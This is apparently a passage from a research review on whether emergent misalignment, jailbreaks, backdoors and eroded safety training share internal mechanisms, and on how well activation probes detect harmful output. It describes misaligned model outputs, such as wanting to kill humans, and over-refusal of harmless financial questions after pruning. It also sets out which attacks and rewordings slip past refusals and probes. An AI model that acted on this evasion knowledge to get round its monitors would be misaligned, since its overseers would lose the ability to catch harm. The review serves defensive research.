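If emergent misalignment involves a persona, it may overlap with jailbreaks that ask a model to play an unrestricted character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found signs of this in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the sparse features active in the two copies as they read the same 44 prompts. Comparing against the good-advice copy removes most effects of fine-tuning in general. The study of features shared by several backdoors did not control for these effects.

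In the harmful copies, features for jailbreak instructions, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. But most of the 200 features that changed most in each direction had no obvious connection to safety. The researchers picked out about 30 per model by reading descriptions of what activates each feature. They specifically looked for jailbreak features, so their selection doesn't show how much those features contribute to the overall change.

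Steering with some of them caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, the most effective feature is normally active on attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Amplifying it in the good-advice copy made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features across the four models, and 25 of them caused misalignment. Random features from the same lists almost never did.

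Steering could also undo misalignment. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced misaligned answers to about 1%, whichever harmful dataset the model had been fine-tuned on. Amplifying a feature for claims about being an assistant lowered the rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in the Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on medical data. But steering with the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reverse it across datasets, so the fine-tuned models may not rely on those features.

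The misbehaviour also varied with the feature. In Gemma 2, one feature produced fantasies of being worshipped, another produced rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced calls for mass mobilisation. This looks more like several related personas than a single evil one.

The overlap with jailbreaks suggests a shared mechanism but is only indirect evidence for one. The Gemma 3 feature activates on text that asks for an evil assistant, and it can make the model act like one. Vetter and colleagues didn't test whether jailbreak prompts succeed because of it. The feature could activate when the model reads a jailbreak that it then refuses. A direct test would suppress the feature during successful persona jailbreaks to see whether refusals return, then repeat this with gibberish suffixes and reworded requests, which don't ask the model to play a character. If only the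 persona jailbreaks stopped working, the shared mechanism would extend to that kind of jailbreak but not to the others.

Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of the training data matters. They collected web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents did, in up to 10.8% of the models' responses. One interpretation is that the model had already learned a villainous character in pretraining, and the question-and-answer format teaches it that the assistant is that character.

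### Is emergent misalignment just lost safety training?

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues for a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a persona. On this account, training on insecure code wears away the earlier training that made the model a safe assistant, so the base model's behaviour returns. Emergent misalignment would then be a form of safety erosion.

He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on insecure code. When asked what it would wish for, a misaligned model had answered that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model assigned this answer a very low probability, while the base and insecure-code models assigned it a much higher one.

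Giordani defined an alignment direction at each layer as the instruction-tuned model's average activation minus the base model's. Along this direction, the insecure-code model was close to the instruction-tuned model in early layers but moved back towards the base model in deeper layers.

A model can move back along one direction without returning to its earlier state. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the instruction-tuned model at (1, 0) and the insecure-code model at (0.5, 3). Along the first coordinate, the insecure-code model is halfway back to the base model. But it is about 3 units from both, because it moved mostly along the second coordinate, which the alignment direction doesn't measure. The direction also includes everything instruction tuning changed, such as the habit of answering in a chat format. And Giordani measured it on the insecure code itself, where the model has learnt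 to write what the instruction-tuned model would avoid.

To explain why fine-tuning on insecure code could lead to other harmful behavior, Giordani compared how instruction tuning had changed the final-layer activations on insecure code and on toxic conversations. The largest change on the toxic conversations pointed in nearly the same direction as the second-largest change on the code. If the model uses this direction to avoid both, weakening it in one setting could affect the other. This is plausible, but he didn't test it by removing or restoring the direction.

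He also found that training on insecure code and training on the same code written for teaching change the weights in different or even opposite directions. This result partly depends on his subtracting the mean from the weight updates. If that mean covered both sets, even nearly identical updates can look opposed. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), with a cosine of −1. Nadaf measured how the first training step on each of these datasets affected misalignment, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.99 across groups of prompts. The insecure version pushed only about 7% harder towards misaligned answers.

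Other findings are difficult to explain by the erosion of safety training alone. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training to erode. In Betley and colleagues' study, models that had learnt to accept harmful requests had clearly lost part of their safety training, yet they rarely produced harmful output when not asked for it. Nadaf's injection experiment made a model misaligned without changing its weights.

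Lost safety training could still contribute. Vetter and colleagues' models had weaker refusal and assistant features, as we would expect if safety training had eroded, and strengthening some of the suppressed features reversed much of the misalignment. But the models also had stronger features for manipulation and jailbreak personas, which the loss of refusals wouldn't by itself produce. An experiment could separate the two effects by restoring only the refusal features in one copy of a misaligned model and suppressing only the persona features in another. Both copies would need testing on harmful requests and harmless questions.

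## Do the routes meet where the harmful answer is written?

Jailbreak prompts, backdoors and fine-tuning can weaken refusal in different ways, and emergent misalignment may not involve weakening it at all. But all four end with a model writing harmful text, and the strongest remaining argument for a shared mechanism is that they depend on the same weights to write it.

The routes necessarily share some weights, because a model uses the same output layer for every word it writes. A shared mechanism is only interesting if it includes weights that are needed for harmful answers and not for other text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for such weights by setting a tiny fraction of a model's weights to zero and testing what the model could still do.

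### Scoring each weight

They removed refusal from a copy of each model and had the copy answer 412 harmful requests. For each answer they computed the loss, which is high when the model considers the answer unlikely:

L = −log p(answer | request)

The score of a weight w is its value times the gradient of this loss, averaged over the answers:

I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L rises as w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so L should change by about −I(w). If I(w) is negative, removing the weight would therefore raise L and make the harmful answers less likely.

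Suppose three weights add up to s, and the model gives the harmful answer with probability σ(s). If the weights are 2, 1 and −2, then s = 1 and the probability is 0.73. The gradient for each weight is σ(s) − 1 = −0.27.

| Weight | Score | Probability of the harmful answer if removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.27 | 0.50 |
| −2 | +0.54 | 0.95 |

The third weight makes the harmful answer less likely, so removing it would be a mistake, but a score that ignored the sign would rank it equal to the first. The score is also only an estimate. Removing the first weight raises L by 1.00, not the estimated 0.54, and removing many weights at once can have effects that their separate scores don't predict.

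Many weights that help write a harmful answer also help write everything else. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions with their answers, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the weights that mattered most:

removed weights = top q for harmful answers − top p for ordinary answers

If the first weight in the example were on the protected list, the method would remove the second instead, and the probability would fall only to 0.50. In the three main models, the protected list was 10 to 18 times as long as the candidate list.

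### What the models lose

Removing about one in 200,000 weights made the models much less harmful. The table shows scores on StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal and 1 to a specific, useful answer to a harmful request. The last two rows use prompts padded with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
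| None | 0.080 → 0.001 | 0.078 → 0.006 | 0.103 → 0.006 |
| Translation and role-play, most successful language | 0.358 → 0.001 | 0.233 → 0.001 | 0.492 → 0.002 |
| 16 invented exchanges | 0.218 → 0.245 | 0.171 → 0.018 | 0.150 → 0.037 |
| 256 invented exchanges | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

This is transfer between routes, because the researchers found the weights using answers from a model whose refusal they had edited out (safety erosion), and removing those weights also stopped jailbreak prompts. But padding the prompt still worked on Llama, and with 16 exchanges, removing the weights made no difference. General abilities fell slightly, with Llama's accuracy on trivia questions dropping from 68% to 64% and its average on a set of reasoning tests from 63% to 58%.

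But the jailbreaks may have failed because refusal had become stronger. After the weights were removed, Llama refused 99% of plain harmful requests, up from 85%. The table therefore doesn't show that the weights produce the harmful answers. The fairer test also removes refusal and supplies the first words of a harmful answer, so the model mostly just has to continue it.

The results of that test depend on where the requests come from. On requests from the collection used to identify the weights, harmfulness fell by 92% to 97%, while trivia accuracy dropped by up to ten percentage points. On requests from a different collection, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the 32-billion-weight Qwen still scored 0.46, compared with 0.13 for the smaller Qwen. So the removed weights contribute to harmful answers even when the models don't refuse, but in two of the three models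 much of the ability remains without them.

Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network, instead of the selected weights, had essentially no effect. Removing the next weights in the ranking did reduce harmfulness, but by less, and by much less in the Qwen models. The selected weights are therefore the most important part of a larger set that has no clear boundary.

Orgad and colleagues also used the same method to remove the weights behind trivia answers. Factual accuracy and harmful writing declined together, so the method can't isolate every ability. Trivia is hard to separate from harmful writing, though, because a useful harmful answer has to contain facts. A narrow habit would be a closer comparison. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies a similar score, also with protected weights, to sycophancy, a model's habit of going along with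 its user, and removes 1,000 weights at a time. If sycophancy were just as easy to separate, finding a compact set of weights for harm would be less remarkable.

#### From malware to hate speech

Different kinds of harm largely share the same weights. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using requests from one category, such as malware, excluding any requests that also belonged to the test category. Removing those weights substantially reduced harmful answers in all the other categories, including hate speech and physical harm. The sets of weights for different harm categories also overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia.

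This is better evidence than two similar directions would be, because the intervention transfers, but it doesn't establish that the weights represent harm as a concept. The answers used for scoring all came from a model complying with requests it had learnt to refuse, so the common element could be compliance with such requests, whatever their subject.

Removing the weights also affected replies to harmless questions, which fits that reading. The researchers asked for ordinary financial advice, a subject close to requests that models refuse, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two Qwen models began 73% and 46% of their replies with an apology but usually went on to answer. The removed weights evidently also help models answer legitimate questions that resemble ones they refuse.

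#### Thirty examples bring much of it back

Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their harmfulness as measured by StrongREJECT. Orgad and colleagues call the recovery partial because the new answers often had the form of a harmful answer without the substance. For example, when asked to develop a tool for writing fake reviews, the original Llama with the same fine-tuning gave a full specification, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-line description. Their StrongREJECT scores were 0.95 and 0.81. A second judge, which rated only how useful the text would be to a malicious user, gave the pruned models many more low scores.

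So the knowledge survives pruning, and a little training can give the model another way to express it. But the experiment doesn't show whether harmful fine-tuning uses the same weights in an intact model, which may rely on the weights it already has instead of building a replacement as a pruned model must. Fine-tuning an intact model first and then removing the weights would test this.

### How training separates harmful writing from the rest

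The separation seems to come largely from training. The developers of OLMo 3 7B released checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can follow the change. The table shows how far Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness at each stage without losing more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. In both columns the model had to continue from the first words of a harmful answer, and in the last column its refusal had also been removed.

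| Stage | Refusal intact | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reward training | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works well only while the model can still refuse, so at that stage it mostly strengthens refusal. After preference training, which rewards the model for preferring the better of two answers, pruning works even when the model can no longer refuse. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first adds a refusal gate and later concentrates the weights for harmful answers in a compact set.

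They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show whether preference training causes this. Results from other models are mixed. Llama 3.1 8B fits the pattern, with reductions of 47.5% before instruction training and 92.2% after. The base version of Qwen2.5 14B already showed a 93.5% reduction, perhaps because its pretraining data contained examples of refusals. In Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the reduction was 65.5% with refusal intact but only 12.2% without it. The method worked best in the two largest models, and it couldn't separate harmful writing from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

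If training creates the separation, the routes may meet in these models but not in others. Routes that converge on a compact set of weights in a large, heavily trained chat model might depend on weights that are much more spread out in a small chat model or a base model.

### Writing harm and recognising it

A model that can no longer write harmful answers might also no longer understand what makes a request harmful. To check, Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. The models refused most of these questions too, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply for every row of the table except the last.

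| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen 14B, original | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

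Most of the ability to recognise and explain harm survives pruning, though less than the paper's summary suggests. The pruned Llama misclassifies about a third of harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen's explanations score more than a point lower. The supplied words may also have helped the models, since for explanations they were the first ten tokens of an expected answer.

Removing the weights behind refusal had the opposite effect. Both models answered harmful requests readily, without any opening words, and wrote worse explanations. One version of Qwen explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which either of two abilities can be damaged while the other is spared, a double dissociation. It is good evidence that refusal and writing depend on different weights. It is less clear which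 weights the models use to recognise harm, because in Llama the researchers couldn't remove detection without also damaging trivia accuracy and coherence.

The result agrees with the evidence for separate harm and refusal directions. It also helps explain why Chua and colleagues found a strong harm signal in Llama while it was writing a harmful answer. If a model uses different weights to write harmful content and to recognise it, it can do both at once.

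### Emergent misalignment mostly uses other weights

Orgad and colleagues suggest that the compact set also explains emergent misalignment. If the same weights produce every kind of harmful output, training that strengthens them for bad medical advice should also strengthen them for every other kind. Their main experiment supports part of this explanation.

They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of bad medical, extreme-sports or financial advice, then had each model answer 1,000 further prompts from the same dataset. They used those answers to score and select weights, removed these weights from the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. Misaligned answers on other subjects became much rarer. Removing weights selected using one kind of advice usually worked about as well when the pruned model was trained on another kind. The weights selected for the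 different kinds of advice also overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia.

The pruned models still learnt to give the bad advice, even on the prompts used to choose the weights, so pruning seems to have removed something specific to the spread of misalignment. This improves on Nadaf's experiment with persona directions, where the block stopped the narrow learning as well as its spread. But the three datasets all consist of advice, and much of the earlier evidence for a shared persona comes from the same datasets. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code because it causes little misalignment in most of the models they used.

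In an appendix, Orgad and colleagues report the most relevant experiment for comparing the routes. They removed the weights for harmful answers, as they had done to stop the jailbreaks, and then fine-tuned the models on bad advice. This reduced misalignment only in some cases, and by much less than removing weights identified from the misaligned advice itself. They take this as a sign that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment are distinct. The result counts against the simplest version of their own explanation, in which both would depend on the same set of weights.

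Fine-tuning may have rebuilt what was missing, as it did with the 30 harmful examples. But this can't fully explain the result, because the models without the misalignment weights went through the same fine-tuning and stayed much better aligned. It would be useful to remove the misalignment weights and test whether the models still comply with harmful requests under a jailbreak. If they did, the separation would hold in both directions.

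None of the eight attacks in the study was a planted backdoor. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers could well depend on the same weights as a jailbreak, because both make the model write something it would otherwise refuse to. A simple test would be to remove those weights from a backdoored model and check whether the trigger still works.

### Where in the network is the gate?

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of an intact ability. A gate should occupy a small part of the network, so they searched for the shortest run of layers where removing the selected weights had the same effect as removing them from every layer. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough: layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Llama, 24 to 29 of 48 in the smaller Qwen, and 40 to 46 of 64 in the larger one.

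The weights for harmful answers are few but more spread out. In Llama, the shortest range that worked was layers 2 to 17, half the network. In the Qwen models, half the network wasn't enough. So the routes don't meet at a single point that a defender could protect.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, place the gate in the final layer instead. They gave six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for tutorials on making a bomb and making a book. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured the change in the model's predictions for the next token:

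indirect effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Here |P − Q| is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, and it can be at most 2. If the two runs start 1.2 apart and copying a component reduces that distance to 0.9, the component has an indirect effect of 0.3. This method is called causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching.

Late layers had positive effects, and the final layer had a negative one. MLP blocks had larger effects than attention, about 0.15 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct but only 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLP blocks produce both the harmful content and a signal about its harmfulness, and that a sparse set of neurons in the final layer uses this signal to determine whether the model answers or refuses.

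The measurements don't support that much detail. A safety-trained model would normally refuse the bomb tutorial and write the book tutorial. Moving its prediction towards the harmless run could therefore mean a shift from refusing to answering, or just from words about bombs to words about books, and neither involves writing a harmful answer. No small block of neurons had a significant effect on its own, which fits an effect spread over many neurons at least as well as it fits a sparse gate.

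The layer results also don't match the method described. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing all of a layer's hidden states. Everything later in the network depends only on those states, so a full replacement should reproduce the harmless run exactly and give the largest possible effect at every layer. They report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last, so the intervention must have replaced less than the full state. In their one worked case, the bomb and book pair, the model's most likely next token was "calor" before the intervention and "shelter" after it at two of the late layers, and neither looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

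In both studies, recognising harm is a separate step from producing it, and refusal blocks an ability the model still has. The studies may disagree about location because they measure different things. Weights in the middle layers could determine whether the model refuses, and late MLP blocks could turn that decision into words. A test based on the next token would then register the decision most strongly in those late blocks.

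*Perturbation Probing* (2026) offers some support for this division. In Qwen3 4B, the 20 neurons most closely tied to safety responses were all in the last fifth of the network. Disabling the top 50 changed the wording of the model's replies without producing harmful content, and made one refusal firmer. If these neurons controlled whether the model complied, disabling them should have had a larger effect. A direct test would be to remove the refusal weights from the middle layers and repeat the patching. If the late effects largely disappeared, the late layers would be carrying out a decision made earlier.

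## Could one detector catch every route?

The simplest way to catch harmful output is to run a classifier on the model's answers, which doesn't require knowing whether a jailbreak prompt, a trigger or a bad fine-tuning run produced them. A detector inside the model is therefore worth building only if it works earlier, uses less compute, or catches harm that isn't visible in the text.

### Probes against text classifiers

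*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the most direct comparison. It describes systems that stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It missed answers whose harmful meaning was clear only from the prompt, and requests whose harmful parts were scattered through harmless text. An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt, roughly halved the rate at which human testers found serious weaknesses, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. So a text classifier can detect some hidden harm just by reading more text.

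The team then trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 while it answered. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, when both flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's big advantage is that it needs much less computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

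The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of attacks were also less similar than those of two text classifiers, and averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the Haiku classifier. Over a month of real traffic, this system would have refused 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any system compared. But at the exchange classifier's rate, testers would find one or no serious weaknesses in that many attempts about half the time, so it isn't clear that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

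The probe learnt from another classifier's labels for the text, and the tests covered only jailbreaks of unmodified models. The tests are good evidence that a probe takes little compute and adds something to a text classifier, but not that it would catch harm no text classifier could detect.

Google DeepMind's probes are applied only to the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On a weighted error measure that penalises false alarms most, their chosen probe scored 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% when prompted to do the same classification, and the smaller Flash Lite scored 3.71%. The paper says that another probe outperforms all the language models, but that probe's reported error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The probes cost less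 than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the chosen probe for most cases and Flash for the 8% where the probe's scores were least decisive gave a lower error than Flash alone, though with wide error bars.

In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that a linear probe with 5,377 weights outscored larger language models and dedicated guard models on a set of harmful and harmless prompts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls the evidence for using model internals mixed. For instance, probes did at least as well as text monitors at predicting unsafe answers from a model's written reasoning, but access to internals didn't help an AI agent audit other models.

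A good probe can therefore save money. The case for a single detector that covers all four routes asks for much more:

1. All four routes bring the model into a common internal state.
2. That state is visible early enough to stop the harm.
3. Harmless use seldom produces it.
4. It stays recognisable in new models and under new attacks.

### Is there a common state to detect?

The obvious signs for a single detector to look for are a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. Both vary among jailbreaks, and neither has much to do with an emergently misaligned model's reply to a harmless question. Detectors have also transferred poorly between cases. Probes often failed on jailbreak methods absent from their training data, and in Llama, a classifier trained on one backdoor performed close to chance on the others. Misalignment directions from advice and from insecure code barely resembled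 each other.

Even a detector that works well may only be repeating the model's own decision. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treat a detector's score as a mixture:

s = aJ + bP + noise

J is the model's judgement of how harmful the request is, and P is its inclination to refuse. A detector that mostly tracks P is of little use against attacks that suppress refusal, because lowering P also lowers the detector's score.

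To find out which one a detector follows, they compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the AUROC with which the detector on model A predicts A's refusals, and π_B the same for model B. The statistic is

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both detectors responded only to the request, they would rank the requests identically, so if π_A were 0.7, π_B would be 0.3 and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each detector follows its own model's decisions.

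Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models, using harmful and harmless requests in new wordings. Scores taken at the end of the request were largely independent of each model's decision whether to refuse, but they weren't very good at detecting harm. In all 15 models, Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on the harm signal at that position, ranked harmful requests less accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Scores taken just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same number of false alarms. But these scores followed the refusal decision, and part of the gain came from refusals worded in ways the researchers' phrase list didn't cover.

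A detector's performance matters most on the requests a model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim of each request the same. Over eight tries per request, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Karne then set each detector to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the indirect versions, two activation probes and Latent Guard caught 66% to 71% of the requests the model refused, but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. The best text guard caught 55% of the answered ones.

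The misses occurred because the harm signal was too weak. For requests the model answered, the signal averaged 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above its level on harmless prompts, below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. The model tends to answer requests that produce a weak harm signal, so a detector that relies on the same signal tends to miss them. Fine-tuning a text guard on such rewrites raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89%. Better training data might also improve a probe, but only if the activations for these requests still differ from those for harmless ones.

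A third candidate is the state a model is in while it writes harmful text. All four routes lead to this state, and Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal signals partly or fully recovered once Llama had begun a harmful answer. This makes the first premise much more plausible. But a detector for this state mostly picks up what an output classifier could find in the text, so its remaining advantages are that it needs less compute and may be faster.

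### Early enough to act

Detectors that read the prompt's activations can stop an answer before it starts. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares the activations at the last token with those from about 65,000 labelled examples. At each layer, the score is the share of the nearest examples that were attacks, so 8 attacks among the 10 nearest examples gives 0.8. The detector averages these scores over a range of layers and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. With every setting tuned for one small model, Phi-3.5, it reached an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1 on attacks delivered as text or images. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

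Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, stack the activations from many prompts into a three-way array of prompts, tokens and dimensions. They split the array into a few recurring patterns and train a classifier on how strongly each prompt shows them. Their defence then skips the layers where a new prompt looks most like a jailbreak. In an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. The experiment is unusual in combining two routes, abliteration and jailbreak prompts. However, the 78% measures the whole defence rather than detection alone, and skipping layers could stop a harmful answer simply by degrading the model's output.

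A detector that acts before the answer also has to predict whether an attack will work. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, separate the two questions for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. For each attention head they compute

ρ = attention to the developer's instructions / (attention to those instructions + attention to the outside text)

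One probe uses these ratios to predict whether the text contains planted instructions, and another predicts whether the model will obey them. The system rejects the input only when both predictions are positive. Most jailbreak detectors are trained on only the first kind of label, so they count attacks as successful even when the model would have refused them.

Detectors that run during the answer face the opposite problem, because a harmful answer often opens harmlessly. Suppose every token in a harmful exchange has the label "harmful". A probe trained on those labels learns to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving position t a weight of

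wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

in training, where zₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. For positions with scores of −3, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%, so the probe learns almost entirely from the passage that looks worst.

A signal may detect attacks, but only slowly. *TERM* (2026) compares six signals over the first 32 steps of an answer, averaged over 21 model-attack pairs, with thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms. The best signal flagged 65% of attack prompts by step 4 and 77% by step 32. Attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention, flagged 46% by step 4 and 75% by step 32. These figures also count attack prompts whether or not the answers were harmful.

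*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) proposed reading the first few tokens of the reply to catch attacks that supply the opening of the answer. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported. That leaves a theoretical argument that a detector which passes anything resembling harmless activations at one layer will miss an attack that produces such activations. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show how often real attacks produce them.

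Fast detection matters most for AI agents, which can do damage before they finish answering. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains monitors on long agent sessions, with a label for each chunk instead of one for the whole session. Probes can detect some backdoors even earlier. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe identified triggered prompts before the model had written any code.

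### How often harmless use sets it off

A probe can score almost perfectly by learning something that merely accompanies attacks in its training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this in six open models working as agents. In the usual test, a probe has to distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same session. The probes' median AUROC was 0.99, but a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.96 to 0.98.

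They then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. The median AUROC fell to 0.87, and at the default threshold the probes flagged 80% of these clean cases. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as the attack. The probes had learnt something about injections, but much of their response was to the stage of the conversation and the look of the text.

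Adding clean cases like these to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.98 and cut the false alarms to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught 95% of the attacks that fooled the agent. But in applications they hadn't seen in training, they flagged 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the original probes. Prompt injection is not one of the four routes, but the same problem could affect detectors for jailbreaks and backdoors.

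Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 80% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.8% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in 12,500 harmless requests. This is why both companies use probes to decide what a classifier that needs more compute should check. A 1% false-alarm rate may be low enough for that purpose but far too high for refusing requests outright.

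Running a separate detector for each route raises the overall false alarm rate. If four independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%. To keep the total at 1%, each would have to flag only about 0.25%, and would miss more harmful output as a result.

Real detectors aren't independent. When Karne combined pairs of detectors, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pair had a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, slightly below the 2.0% expected if they were independent. It missed 108 of 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single guard missed 116 at the same 1.8% false-alarm rate, so adding a second detector caught only eight more. In most pairs, the two detectors tended to miss the same requests. Detectors for different routes might complement each other better, because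 a backdoor detector and a persona detector would detect different things.

### New models, longer prompts and newer attacks

Probes can fail without a new kind of attack, simply because prompts are longer. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, mostly filled with computer code. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. If ten tokens score 10 and the rest 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.001 in one of 100,000. Taking the highest score instead solves this, but then a single odd token can set off a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt. The probe they chose averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table shows how often four probes and a prompted language model were wrong.

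| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Chosen probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
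| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

No detector in the study was best at everything. The chosen probe handles long prompts and known jailbreaks better than Flash does, but it misses twice as many of the attacks that another model rewrote as stories. The only probe that catches nearly all of those rewritten attacks also flags 44% of long harmless prompts.

Moving to a new model usually means rebuilding the detector. Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on Gemma 4 E2B using settings chosen on other models, but they had to collect new reference activations from it. On text, the F1 score was 0.62 with the old threshold and 0.79 after they reset it. The need to rebuild fits Chang and colleagues' finding that refusal signals are similar across separate training runs but lie in different coordinates.

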